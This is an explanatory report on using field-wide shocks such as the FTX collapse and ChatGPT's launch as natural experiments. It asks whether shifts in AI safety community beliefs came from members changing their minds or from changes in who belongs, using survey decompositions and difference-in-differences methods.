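# Field-wide shocks as natural experiments on AI safety membership and beliefs

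## Changed minds or changed membership: the question and the arithmetic

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and advocacy that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. People in the field disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are. Surveys of them and of several neighbouring groups usually report an average. For example, a group's average estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe might be 22% in one survey and 23% or 15% in the next, after a major event.

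Such a movement can occur because existing members changed their minds, or because some members left and others with different opinions joined, even if nobody changed their mind. Both can produce the same average. The difference matters to anyone who treats a field's level of concern as evidence. An outsider learns something about AI when concern rises because members weighed new facts, but learns mostly about the group when it rises because doubters left.

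Events that strike a whole field at once can help separate changed minds from changed membership. This report calls such an event a *shock* if it is sudden and the beliefs and departures under study did not cause it. Two shocks came nineteen days apart in November 2022: the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor to AI safety work, and OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT. A shock can create a *natural experiment*, a comparison in which an outside event, rather than the researcher, determines who is exposed to what and when.

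### Four populations

The data on these shocks come from four groups of people.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can, and it has supplied much of the AI safety field's people and money. It has no membership list, and the nearest thing to a census is the EA Survey. *Please Take the EA Survey 2024* (2024) invited anyone who broadly identifies with effective altruism or has any engagement with the community, "however loosely". Many EAs care mainly about global poverty or animal welfare, so the people eligible for the survey include plenty who have never worked on AI.

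The people who do AI safety work for a living are a smaller group. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that there were about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 (300 in technical research, 100 in policy, governance and advocacy) and about 1,100 in 2025 (600 and 500). The author listed organisations, looked at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and then made a self-described intuitive guess for each organisation. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, rather than the 30 listed. Another noticed that the estimated technical headcount for 2016 had more than doubled, from under 50 in the earlier version of the analysis to over 100 in the new one.

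The wider population of AI researchers is far larger. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) counted 165,226 distinct authors on 43,325 AI papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024. They wrote to 99,516 of them in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. When asked what one thing most worried them about AI, 3% of respondents gave an answer about existential risk. The longest-running survey of this population is by the research group AI Impacts, whose organiser ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the group's *FAQ*. The 2023 round reached 2,778 researchers and included a question about the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control.

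The fourth population exists only because the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, assembled it. The institute launched this panel of 339 chosen experts in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the first three rounds, in which the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* lists AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers among the people whose views the panel tracks every month.

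One person can belong to all four populations. A researcher at a safety organisation, for example, may call herself an EA, publish machine learning papers and sit on the panel. The overlap between EAs and AI safety researchers is especially large. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports on separate questionnaires for the two groups, but some people could reasonably have filled in either. Open Philanthropy, a leading funder of EA, has also funded a panel of AI experts. Its *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records a grant of $1,071,000 over two years, under its programme on risks from advanced AI. Sharing a funder with EA does not make the panel's members EAs, but it is a reason to look at how the organisers chose them.

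The overlap is a tiny share of AI researchers at large. If all 1,100 safety workers were among the 165,226 authors, they would make up 0.7% of the total. If every one of them raised their estimated probability of catastrophe by 30 percentage points, the average over all authors would rise by 0.2 points. Even total upheaval in the safety field would not show up in a survey of AI researchers.

A finding about one population is therefore weak evidence about another, partly because the populations differ in size and partly because the same shock affects them differently. The FTX collapse was a scandal within EA and a loss of income for some safety researchers, but it probably meant little to the typical computer vision researcher. The surveys also ask different questions. The 3% in the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues is the share of people who name existential risk as their chief worry, and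 a respondent who thinks extinction has a 10% chance could still answer "misinformation". AI Impacts asks for probabilities instead, so the difference between the two surveys' numbers does not measure a change in opinion. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities because they think it hides how varied and uncertain researchers' concerns are.

### What counts as a member, and as leaving

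Separating changed minds from changed membership requires a definition of membership, and there are at least four usable criteria. A person may hold a job in the field, hold a grant for work in it, answer its surveys, or describe themselves as a member. Depending on the criterion, a person leaves the field when their job ends or changes, their grant lapses without a successor, they stop answering surveys, or they stop describing themselves as a member.

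The same person can count as a member by some of these measures and not by others. For example, a doctoral student who loses her FTX-funded grant might continue the same AI safety research with university money, stop calling herself an EA out of embarrassment, and delete the next EA Survey invitation unread. She has left by grant, self-description and survey response, but she still does the same work every day. A study that uses survey response will wrongly count her as a loss to the field, along with anyone who was too busy to respond that month.

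Definitions of membership can also disagree about who has joined. One commenter on *EA is probably undergoing "Evaporative Cooling" right now*, a December 2022 EA Forum post, said that this was their first contribution to the site, that they did not identify as an EA, and that the attacks on EA over FTX had annoyed them. This person had never been a member by self-description, but under the EA Survey's rule, which counts anyone with any engagement, they had just joined, partly because of the scandal.

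The best criterion for membership depends on the question. Jobs and grants suit questions about how much safety work gets done, while self-description better suits questions about who identifies with the group's beliefs. A study should not switch criteria partway, for instance by taking beliefs from a survey and exits from staff lists, because people who have left the staff lists may still be in the survey.

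### The identity

Once the criterion is fixed, everybody who was ever a member around the time of a shock falls into one of three groups. *Stayers* are members both before and after it, *leavers* only before, *entrants* only after. Write S0 and S1 for the stayers' average belief before and after the shock, L0 for the leavers' average before it, and E1 for the entrants' average after it. Let *l* be the share of the old members who left and *e* the share of the current members who are new. Then:

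Old average = (1 − l) S0 + l L0 = S0 − l (S0 − L0)

New average = (1 − e) S1 + e E1 = S1 + e (E1 − S1)

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

**Change in the average = (S1 − S0) + l (S0 − L0) + e (E1 − S1)**

The first term is the average *within-person change* among stayers. The other two add up to the *composition change*, which comes from who left and who arrived. The equation is an arithmetic identity, so it holds exactly for any group with at least one stayer.

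Consider a community of 100 people whose members estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe.

| Group | People | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayers | 80 | 25% | 27% |
| Leavers | 20 | 10% | unknown |
| Entrants | 40 | unknown | 15% |
| Whole community | 100, then 120 | 22% | 23% |

Here *l* is 20/100 and *e* is 40/120. The stayers contribute 27 − 25 = +2 points. Exits contribute 0.2 × (25 − 10) = +3, because the people who left had been pulling the average down. Entries contribute one third of (15 − 27), which is −4. The total is +1, so the published average shows a community that is slightly more worried. It does not show that a fifth of the original members left, that a third of the later members were new, or that the stayers' average rose by twice as much as the published one.

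A country's average productivity can rise because its firms improve or because weak firms close. In *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, Melitz and Polanec (2015) derive the same three terms for surviving, exiting and entering firms. (Their formula also tracks changes in firms' market shares, which drop out in a survey where each person counts once.) Their main argument is about which benchmark to use. The identity above, like theirs, compares leavers with stayers *before* the shock and entrants with stayers *after* it. Earlier methods compared all three groups with one fixed benchmark, such as the old overall average. In the example, that benchmark is 22% and gives +0.9 for stayers, +2.4 for exits and −2.3 for entries. These also add up to +1, but the first figure is less than half of the stayers' actual change. In Melitz and Polanec's version, the stayers'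 term is the change that would have appeared with no entry or exit. They found that the older methods misattributed up to 10 percentage points of growth in Slovenian manufacturing, where productivity rose by 40% to 50% between 1995 and 2000.

The identity works for means and for percentages, such as the share of members who rank AI as the top priority, since a percentage is a mean of zeros and ones. It does not work for medians, which surveys of AI risk often report to keep a few extreme answers from dominating. Filling in S0 and L0 separately also requires knowing which of the earlier respondents later left.

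The entry term is especially likely to matter in a fast-growing field. If the AI safety workforce grew from 400 to 1,100 between 2022 and 2025, then at least 700 of the 1,100, or 64%, were new. With that share, a five-point gap between newcomers and stayers would shift the average by more than three points even if nobody changed their mind. The 64% is rough, since full-time equivalents are not people and part of the growth may reflect a longer list of organisations in the later count. But the true share would have to be much lower for newcomers not to matter.

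### People who change their minds and then leave

The first term covers only stayers. Some people leave *because* they changed their minds, and they count as exits in the identity, with their earlier belief.

This may be common in groups where a belief marks membership. *Changing Minds* (2026) draws on social psychology to argue that on contested questions, holding the wrong belief puts a person outside the group, so changing the belief means leaving. If beliefs about AI risk work that way in some circles, later surveys of members will leave out the people whom a shock moved furthest toward the unpopular view.

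In an extreme case, the identity can miss a large change in beliefs entirely. Suppose 100 members all put the risk at 25%. A shock convinces 20 of them that the figure is 10%, and they quit. The rest keep their estimate and nobody joins. The average is 25% before and after, and all three terms of the identity are zero, although a fifth of the original members sharply lowered their estimates. If the "before" survey had instead taken place a few weeks later, when those 20 had changed their minds but not yet left, the same history would have produced an initial average of 22%, and the later rise to 25% would have appeared as an exit effect of +3 points.

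The missing quantity is L1, the leavers' average belief after the shock. With it, one can write down the average change of mind among everybody who belonged at the start:

(1 − l)(S1 − S0) + l (L1 − L0)

In the worked example of 100 members, this comes to 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (L1 − 10). If the leavers' beliefs did not move, L1 is 10% and the original members became 1.6 points more worried on average. If the leavers fell to 2%, the average change among the original members is zero, even though the stayers rose by 2 points. The membership data are consistent with both cases.

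The gap matters less for firms, because Melitz and Polanec can treat a closed factory's productivity as something that no longer exists. People who leave a movement still have opinions, but asking about them means keeping these people's addresses and writing to them after they have lost interest, which an ordinary survey of members is not set up to do.

### Evaporative cooling

One well-known hypothesis makes a prediction about the exit term. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, started from the observation that cults sometimes seem to come out of a failed prophecy or a scandal more fervent than they went in. The usual explanation was cognitive dissonance: people who have given away their property for a belief cannot bear to have been wrong, so they look for reasons to believe it harder. On that account each individual becomes more extreme. Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality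 and an early advocate of AI safety research, proposed that the group could become more extreme without anyone in it doing so. Physicists cool a trapped gas by letting the fastest atoms escape, each of which carries off more than its share of energy. In a shaken group, he suggested, the relative sceptics are the first to walk out, and those who remain are on average more convinced. (A commenter on LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, credited the political theorist Russell Hardin with an earlier version of the mechanism.)

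Dissonance predicts that S1 exceeds S0. Evaporative cooling predicts that L0 is below S0, which makes the exit term positive. That term equals the share of members who leave times the gap in belief between leavers and stayers, so it is small unless both are substantial. If 5% of members leave and they were 10 points less worried than the rest, the average rises by half a point. Cooling can also occur while the average falls. If the stayers in the example had remained at 25%, the exits would still have added three points, but the less worried newcomers would have more than offset that gain, and the overall figure would have fallen from 22% to 21.7%.

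*Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* describes a second stage that complicates the accounting. Once the moderates leave, the undecided hear only one side, and those who remain may then talk one another into stronger views. This would appear as within-person change among stayers, even though the exits caused it. The identity correctly divides the total change into terms, but it doesn't show whether one term caused another.

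The essay's evidence is anecdotal. After the disclosure of Ayn Rand's affair with Nathaniel Branden, a substantial part of her Objectivist movement followed Branden into a looser version of the philosophy, and the organisation that stayed loyal to Rand was reportedly more fanatical than the original circle. On a transhumanist mailing list, a few social democrats insulted the libertarians until most of them quit or stopped posting, and the list's politics moved to the left. Neither anecdote includes a measurement of anyone's beliefs before they left.

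The essay's other case, the flying-saucer group in the 1956 book *When Prophecy Fails*, has held up less well. Yudkowsky mentions a member who walked out as soon as the saucer failed to land, and asks whether that person was likely to be an average believer or a relative sceptic. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, went through newly unsealed archives and found that the group's beliefs had not hardened. Its leader recanted, and the members dispersed and soon abandoned the beliefs. In the terms used here, *l* was close to 1, so there was no core of stayers left to be extreme. Kelly also points to survivorship bias in the wider literature, since a cult that outlives its failed prophecy is much easier to find and study than one that does not. Of five groups that an influential 1985 review cited as survivors, two had disintegrated at once, one had lost a great many members and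 the fate of another could not be verified.

The December 2022 EA Forum post applied the hypothesis to EA a month after FTX failed. One reader refused to update on it, saying that its only empirical support was the three anecdotes in the original essay. Another predicted the opposite, that the people most likely to leave were those who cared deeply about transparency and evidence and felt that EA's leading institutions had betrayed both. Such people hold the movement's principles more strongly than most, so if we measure conviction, their departure makes the exit term negative.

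Estimates of AI risk are also hard to infer from commitment to EA, because the two are separate. A disillusioned idealist may put the chance of catastrophe at 50% or at 1%. Even a study that proved the least committed EAs had left after FTX would not show whether their leaving raised or lowered the average estimate of AI risk. Showing that requires the leavers' own estimates from before the collapse.

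## When an event can serve as a natural experiment

Even if every leaver's beliefs are recorded, the identity only describes how a group's average belief changed, not how much of that change the shock caused. Some people leave in any ordinary year, and members change their minds about AI for reasons unrelated to the shock. If 20 of a community's 100 members leave in the year of a scandal, and 12 leave in a typical year, the scandal probably accounts for about eight of the departures.

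To estimate the effect of a shock, a researcher has to estimate what the same people would have believed, and whether they would have stayed in the field, if it had not happened. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, so the researcher has to infer it from people or periods that the shock affected less or not at all. Experimenters make such comparisons fair by assigning people to groups at random, but a comparison based on a shock is fair only if the event's timing and reach were unrelated to how beliefs were already changing.

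### Four conditions

In practice, an event must meet four conditions to serve as a natural experiment. *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design* (Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández, 2020) reviews 44 published studies of events that occurred during an opinion survey, and most of the failures described here come from that review.

The event has to come as a surprise. Voters can often see an election result coming and adjust their attitudes before polling day, so a survey from the week before already includes part of the effect. Some people may also put off a questionnaire until they know who won, so those who respond before and after the result may differ in how much they care about it. Some results are more surprising than others. Muñoz and his co-authors contrast the German Christian Democrats' expected victory in 2017 with Donald Trump's surprise victory in 2016.

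The outcome being studied must not have caused the event. Suppose a safety organisation closes because its staff have stopped believing in its mission. A researcher who compared their beliefs before and after the closure would mistake the doubts that caused it for its effect. Timing can cause a subtler version of the problem, even when the event surprises the public. For example, the editor of a partisan newspaper with evidence of a politician's corruption might choose the publication date with public opinion in mind, and run the story on a day when bigger news will bury it.

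A researcher can attribute an outcome to one channel only if the event affected the outcome through that channel alone. After a terrorist attack, the government makes statements and announces policies, the opposition decides whether to support them, and the press sets the tone of its coverage. A change in trust afterwards is the joint effect of the attack and these responses. It can support a claim about attacks and their aftermath, but not one about fear of terrorism alone. The FTX collapse was both a scandal and a loss of grants for AI safety researchers, so a fall in their numbers would not by itself show which of the two made people leave.

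Finally, the event must not coincide with another event that could change the outcome. The 2016 attack in Nice took place during the Bastille Day celebrations, so a rise in patriotic feeling that week could be due to the attack or to the national holiday, and a larger sample would not separate the two. Comparing a survey from before November 2022 with one from after has the same problem, because FTX collapsed and ChatGPT was released that month.

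### An event in the middle of a survey

The simplest design uses a single survey that was already under way when the event happened. The researcher compares people who answered before the event with people who answered after it, and treats the difference as the event's effect. Everyone gets the same questions within a few weeks or months, so little else has time to change. The design also assumes that when people answer is unrelated to what they would have said without the event.

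Muñoz and colleagues use the example of the January 2015 attack on the French satirical magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, which happened during the French interviews for the European Social Survey. On a scale from 0 to 10, people who answered after the attack were 0.88 points more satisfied with the government than people who answered before it, a difference of almost half a standard deviation. But they were also younger, better educated, harder to reach and less likely to have voted for the governing party. The researchers then kept only the interviews from the 20 days on either side of the attack, about 300 out of 1,867, and reweighted them so that the two groups matched on age, education, past vote and other traits. This raised the estimate slightly, to 1.07 points.

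Early and late respondents usually differ like this. In 18 of the 21 countries in that survey, people who took more attempts to contact were interviewed later. Early and late respondents can also differ by region, because interviewers often finish one region before they start the next. *Nonrandom Timing, Biased Inference?* (2026), a thesis from the University of California, Los Angeles, argues that even when an event is a complete surprise, the people interviewed before it can come from different places than those interviewed after it.

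The problem is worse when the event itself changes who answers the survey. During the 2012 US presidential campaign, polls showed a surge for Mitt Romney after his first debate with Barack Obama. *The Mythical Swing Voter*, by Gelman, Goel and colleagues, checked such swings against a panel of 83,283 people, polled repeatedly over the last 45 days of the campaign, according to a summary on Good Authority, a political science site. A candidate's apparent slump came mostly from supporters who temporarily stopped answering polls. *Don't believe the bounce* (2016) reports that changes in the proportions of Democrats and Republicans who responded explained two thirds of the apparent swings, and that fewer than 2% of respondents changed their preference in the final month.

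EAs who were embarrassed by FTX could easily have skipped the survey, just as Romney's supporters were less likely to answer polls in a bad week for his campaign. Checking for this requires a record of the people who declined, which an open web survey doesn't have. Even among the 44 published studies, most of which had better data, only eight analysed non-response.

### A break in a time series

Some quantities, such as donations, sign-ups or forum posts, are recorded continuously. With enough data from before the event, a researcher can project the trend past it and estimate the effect as the gap between the projection and the actual figures. Suppose a forum has 5,000 active members when a scandal breaks and has been gaining 100 a month. If it has 4,900 three months later, the estimated loss is 400 members rather than 100, because the trend would have brought it to 5,300.

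This estimate is only as accurate as the projection. For example, forum activity may dip every December regardless of the news. Neighbouring months also resemble one another, so three low readings in a row are weaker evidence than three independent ones. The estimate also includes the effects of anything else that changed at around the same time.

Few surveys of beliefs are frequent enough for the method. AI Impacts had run only two rounds of its survey of AI researchers when ChatGPT appeared, too few to show whether the trend until then was steady.

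### Comparing more and less exposed groups

Difference-in-differences uses a second group, rather than an extended trend, to stand in for the counterfactual. Karim and Webb (2026), in *Good Controls Gone Bad*, describe the simplest case, in which a policy takes effect in one region and not in another. For a shock the formula is:

**Effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (less exposed after − less exposed before)**

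If the exposed group's average estimate of AI risk rises from 20% to 26% and the less exposed group's rises from 15% to 18%, the estimated effect is 6 − 3 = 3 percentage points. The groups can start at different levels, and anything that moved both equally cancels out.

The key assumption is *parallel trends*: without the shock, the two averages would have changed by the same amount. Write Y₀(0) and Y₁(0) for the beliefs that a person would hold before and after the date of the shock if it never happened. Then the assumption is

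**E[Y₁(0) − Y₀(0) | exposed] = E[Y₁(0) − Y₀(0) | less exposed]**

where E stands for an average. Nobody can check this directly, because once the shock has happened there are no exposed people living without it. Researchers look at earlier periods instead. If the gap between the groups had already been widening by a point a year, part of the 3-point "effect" was probably on its way regardless.

A field-wide shock brings a further difficulty, since everyone is exposed to some degree. Suppose ChatGPT raised every researcher's estimate by 10 points, and by another 2 among those who work on language models. Comparing language-model researchers with the rest would give an effect of only 2 points, because any change the groups share cancels out. A result of zero would mean that greater exposure had no additional effect, but the shock could still have had a large effect on everyone.

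### When the people in the survey change

The formula uses four averages, and in a repeated cross-section each comes from a different set of people. Suppose half of an exposed group are students, who put the risk at 10%, and half are professionals, who put it at 30%, so the average is 20%. If a shock drives out half the students but changes nobody's mind, the average rises to 23.3%. If the less exposed group's average stays the same, difference-in-differences gives an effect of 3.3 points, even though the only change was in who belonged to the exposed group.

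Sant'Anna and Xu (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences with Compositional Changes*, use the example of a 2013 study of Napster, the music-sharing service, which drew on US household spending data from 1996 to 2002, when the internet was spreading quickly. Early internet users were younger, richer and better educated than later ones, who included more households that would never have paid much for recorded music. Average spending on music among internet users would therefore have fallen somewhat even without Napster, so a comparison that ignores this change overstates the damage Napster did.

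Their remedy is to compare like with like. Write m for the average belief among people with measured traits X, with labels for group and period. For each exposed person in the later survey, the researcher predicts what someone with those traits would have believed without the shock, and then averages the gaps between actual and predicted beliefs:

**Effect = average of [Y − m(exposed, before, X) − (m(less exposed, after, X) − m(less exposed, before, X))]**

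In the example, later students are compared with earlier students, and later professionals with earlier professionals. Both gaps are zero, so the estimate is zero too. Parallel trends now has to hold only among people with the same traits, but every combination of traits must appear in all four samples. Sant'Anna and Xu combine these predictions with a reweighting of respondents, so that a more accurate model of who falls into which sample can offset a less accurate model of beliefs, and vice versa.

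They also ran simulations with 1,000 respondents, in which they knew the true effect. When the mix of people changed, an older estimator that assumes a stable mix was off by 4.4, with a true effect of 4.3. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect less than 1% of the time, compared with 95% for the new estimator. When the mix was stable, both were accurate, but the new estimator's intervals were 36% wider (5.1 against 3.8). Matching the older estimator's precision would take about 85% more respondents, who would be hard to recruit from a small community.

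Comparing the two estimators also tests whether the change in composition is distorting the answer, which it is if they differ by more than chance would explain. In the simulations, the test detected the problem more than 99% of the time at the usual 5% threshold. Sant'Anna and Xu also reanalysed a study of whether lower tariffs between South Africa and Mozambique reduced bribery. For bribes relative to the value of a shipment, the new estimator gave an effect about twice as large as the older one, but the test did not reject stable composition (p = 0.175, after allowing for similarities among related products). Passing the test is therefore only weak evidence of stable composition when the estimates are noisy. Sant'Anna and Xu also warn against using the test to choose an estimator, because the final result's error rates would then differ from the stated ones.

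Other estimators differ in whether they can handle a changing sample at all. Of the seven that Karim and Webb compare, only their own and a flexible form of ordinary regression can. (For two of the others, that verdict comes from simulations alone.)

All these corrections work only for traits that the survey measured. The professionals in the example averaged 30%, but half of them could have been at 20% and half at 40%. If the half at 20% left, and they had the same ages, jobs and nationalities as the half that stayed, the estimator would compare the remaining professionals, at 40%, with the earlier average of 30%. It would then count the doubters' departure as a 10-point change of mind. The test can miss this too, because both estimators use the same list of traits. If doubters of every age and profession leave in equal proportion, the measured mix does not change.

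Adjusting for additional traits introduces a new bias if the shock has changed them. For example, a scandal may change how engaged respondents feel with the community, so adjusting for engagement could bias the comparison. Muñoz and colleagues give the example of a study of a scandal that adjusts for support for the governing party. The people who still support the party after the scandal are a different and more loyal group than those who supported it before.

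In their election research, Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) adjusted the same kind of panel data for party affiliation, which predicts an American's vote unusually well. Nothing on a typical survey of EAs or AI researchers predicts their estimate of AI risk nearly as well, except their own answer to the same question the year before. Adjusting for that earlier answer requires surveying the same people twice.

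### Four kinds of member

Surveying the same people twice keeps newcomers out of the second sample, but some people will drop out before the second survey. In *Difference-in-Differences with Sample Selection*, Rathnayake, Negi and colleagues (2024) classify people by whether they would remain in the data with the event and without it. Applied to membership, this gives four kinds of existing member.

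| Kind of member | If the shock does not happen | If it does |
|---|---|---|
| Stays either way | stays | stays |
| Leaves only because of the shock | stays | leaves |
| Leaves either way | leaves | leaves |
| Stays only because of the shock | leaves | stays |

The last kind, people who stay only because of the event, sounds odd for a scandal but not for other events. In one of the paper's applications, a company let its staff work from home, and some stayed who would otherwise have quit. Likewise, someone who was losing interest in AI safety in the autumn of 2022 may have stayed because of ChatGPT.

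Nobody can tell for certain which kind a given person is, because each person either experiences the shock or doesn't. Stayers in both groups include people who would have stayed either way. But the exposed stayers also include people who stayed because of the shock, and the unexposed stayers also include people who would have left if the shock had reached them. Comparing stayers across the two groups therefore means comparing different mixtures of people.

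In a hypothetical example, two groups of 100 members are identical at the start, and only one is exposed to a shock, which changes nobody's beliefs. In each group, 70 people would stay either way, and their estimates of AI risk rise by 1 point over the year. Another 20 would leave only if exposed. They are already drifting away from the cause, and their estimates fall by 4 points over the same year. The last 10 leave either way.

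The exposed group's stayers are the 70, with an average change of +1. The unexposed group's stayers are the 70 and the 20 together, with an average change of (70 × 1 − 20 × 4) / 90, or −0.1. Difference-in-differences gives an effect of +1.1 points. The error would be the same if exposure had been assigned at random. Following the same people removes differences in their initial worry, but not differences in how their worry would have changed without exposure.

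For this reason, Rathnayake and colleagues focus mainly on the effect on people who would stay whether or not the shock happened. Only these people would give a second survey answer in both cases. The second survey would have no answer from people who leave because of the shock if it happens, from people who stay because of it if it doesn't, or from people who leave either way in both cases. Parallel trends then has to hold only among those who would stay either way, although the effect on them can generally be estimated only as a range, not a single number.

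However, the result covers only the members who stay longest, and misses anyone who changes their mind because of the shock and then leaves.

### Participation and belief after the clergy scandals

The alternative is to keep asking people after they have left. Bottan and Perez-Truglia (2015) did something close to this for the Catholic Church in the United States in *Losing my religion*. They compiled 3,024 local scandals between 1980 and 2010 in which the press reported an accusation of sexual abuse against a member of the clergy. They dated each scandal by its first news article and located it at either the institution where the accused was working at the time or the one where the abuse allegedly took place.

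The design compares places before and after a scandal with places that had none at the time, allowing for permanent differences between places and for changes common to each year. The timing of the scandals had little to do with current religious life, since most of the alleged abuse was decades old and a *Boston Globe* investigation in January 2002 set off many of the accusations. As a check, the researchers estimated the "effect" of a scandal in the two years *before* it broke. For the number of Catholic schools in a ZIP code, this was +0.007, against −0.068 in the long run. The scandals had no effect on schools of other denominations or on employment in supermarkets and car dealerships.

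To measure beliefs, they used the General Social Survey, a repeated cross-section of American adults, and kept only respondents raised Catholic. Upbringing is fixed before any scandal, so the sample includes people who later left the Church, along with their beliefs after the shock.

| Outcome | Effect in years 0–3 | Effect from year 4 | Standard error, from year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies as Catholic | −14.2 points | −10.4 points | 5.1 |
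| Belongs to another religion | +9.9 points | +1.1 points | 3.4 |
| Attends services more than once a month | +7.4 points | −12.2 points | 4.7 |
| Believes in God | +5.7 points | +0.6 points | 6.7 |
| Believes in an afterlife | −1.5 points | +1.2 points | 4.6 |
| Religious employees in the ZIP code | −1.1% | −3.0% | 1.0 |
| Charitable giving on tax returns | −0.3% | −1.3% | 0.4 |

Many Catholics tried other churches in the first few years and then ended up with no religion. Attendance fell by 12 points in the long run, from an average of 61%. Average belief in God and in an afterlife hardly changed.

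Bottan and Perez-Truglia conclude that belief did not fall as far as attendance. The afterlife figures support this well, since a 95% confidence interval computed from the standard error runs from about −8 to +10 points and excludes a drop of 12 points, the size of the fall in attendance. The result for belief in God is borderline because its interval, about −12.5 to +13.7, just includes a drop of that size. Smaller losses are possible on both measures. If half of the people who stopped attending had also stopped believing in an afterlife, belief would have fallen by about 6 points, and the study could easily have missed it.

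Giving is harder to interpret because of the condition about channels. Dividing the 1.3% fall in giving by the 3% fall in religious employment gives 0.43% less giving for each 1% drop in participation, but this estimate is valid only if scandals affected giving solely through participation. Catholics who kept going to Mass but stopped donating out of anger would violate that assumption. The researchers doubt that this was common, because total giving held up in the years when people were trying other churches, and the scandals had no detectable effect on trust in others, voter turnout or the return of census forms.

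The evidence on who leaves is mixed. *Losing the faith*, a study of individual churches in the Archdiocese of Philadelphia, found that a church's link to an accused priest reduced the kinds of behaviour typical of occasional Catholics, which fits the idea that the less committed leave first. But Bottan and Perez-Truglia found a drop in monthly attendance, which means that active members left as well.

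The analogy with AI safety is loose in several ways. The three thousand local scandals happened on different dates, which leaves many unaffected places for comparison, whereas FTX's collapse affected everyone at once. Catholics mostly learn to believe in God as children, and Bottan and Perez-Truglia caution that their results concern people who changed their participation as adults. People usually form their estimates of AI risk as adults, through arguments, and those estimates are probably easier to change. The comparison also suits FTX's collapse much better than ChatGPT's release, because ChatGPT was evidence about AI, while a fraudulent cryptocurrency exchange is not much evidence about AI and an abusive priest is not much evidence about the afterlife.

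The delay also matters, because attendance had not fallen in the first three years and a survey a few months after a scandal would have found no decline. EA also has no counterpart to a Catholic upbringing, a fixed trait that a general survey records for both members and ex-members. Someone who cuts all ties with the movement is no longer eligible for the EA Survey.

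## The FTX collapse in the middle of the 2022 EA Survey

FTX was once the world's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of EA's most influential members. The FTX Foundation and related charities said they had donated $190 million (Gamboa, 2022), and the foundation's Future Fund, a grant programme launched in 2022, planned to give another $100 million. *Why Sam Bankman-Fried’s FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research* (Kahn, 2022) described him as a major donor to AI safety.

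FTX failed within ten days. On 2 November 2022, the news site CoinDesk revealed that about a quarter of the assets of Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, was FTT, a token FTX itself had issued (Blockworks, *FTX began to unravel one year ago today*). Four days later, the head of Binance, a rival exchange, said it would sell its $580 million of FTT. In the selloff that followed, which ABC30 likened to a bank run, customers tried to withdraw their money and FTX stopped paying them. On 11 November, FTX filed for bankruptcy and Bankman-Fried resigned (Morris 2022, *FTX files Chapter 11 bankruptcy, Sam Bankman-Fried resigns as CEO*). The collapse left customers, investors and lenders more than $11 billion short (Neumeister 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, and he is serving a 25-year prison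 sentence.

The annual EA Survey had opened on 30 October, three days before the CoinDesk story, with Moss and Sleegers's (2022) *Announcing EA Survey 2022*. They planned to close it on 1 December but kept it open until 1 January 2023. The survey therefore happened to have the design that Muñoz and colleagues describe, in which an unexpected event occurs during data collection. The survey team treats 7 November, when the price of FTT collapsed, as the last day before the crisis, which leaves nine days of answers before it and about eight weeks after.

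### What the survey recorded

In December, the research organisation that runs the EA Survey, Rethink Priorities, and one of the movement's central organisations, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), added questions about FTX. Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* covers 3,567 people who completed the main survey and 1,312 who answered the FTX questions. Of the 1,312, 1,012 answered them in the main survey and 300 used a separate link for people who had already completed it.

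This skews the FTX sample toward late respondents, who tend to be less engaged with EA. In a comment under the report, Rethink Priorities said that 80.1% of people offered the new questions in the main survey answered them. If everyone who arrived after the change got the offer, about 1,260 people took the survey late and about 2,300 took it early. Only 300 of those 2,300, or 13%, came back to answer questions about FTX. More than three quarters of the answers about FTX therefore come from late respondents.

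For the simplest measure of the effect, respondents in December rated their current satisfaction with the EA community on a ten-point scale and recalled how satisfied they had been at the start of November. The average was 0.54 points lower after the crisis than before it, and the median fell from 8 to 7. Satisfaction had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so the average drop was about a third of a standard deviation.

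The survey also asked whether the crisis had given people concerns about four things.

| The FTX crisis has given me concerns about... | Agreed |
|---|---|
| EA's central organisations, such as CEA | 58% |
| The EA community and its norms | 55% |
| The leaders of those organisations | 48% |
| EA's principles or philosophy | 25% |

Sixty-six percent of respondents disagreed with the last statement. In a separate question, 31% said they had lost substantial trust in EA's public figures or leaders other than FTX and Alameda employees. Rethink Priorities found it reassuring that people had lost more confidence in the community than in its ideas. Bottan and Perez-Truglia found a similar pattern after the clergy scandals, but their sample included people who had left the Church. EAs who rejected the philosophy in November had little reason to fill in a survey about it in December, so 25% may well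 be too low for the people who were members in October.

### Did the collapse cause the drop?

The daily ratings provide a second estimate that doesn't depend on memory. In a generalised additive model, which fits a smooth curve to the ratings rather than a straight line, satisfaction fell after the crisis began. Using a cut-off date other than 7 November did not materially change the trend.

The averages give a rough idea of the size of this fall. Satisfaction averaged 7.16 over the whole survey and 6.95 among people who answered after the collapse. If half of the answers came after the collapse, the earlier average was 7.37 and the fall was about 0.4 points. About 1,260 people responded in December or later, so at least a third of the answers came after the collapse and the fall was at least 0.3 points.

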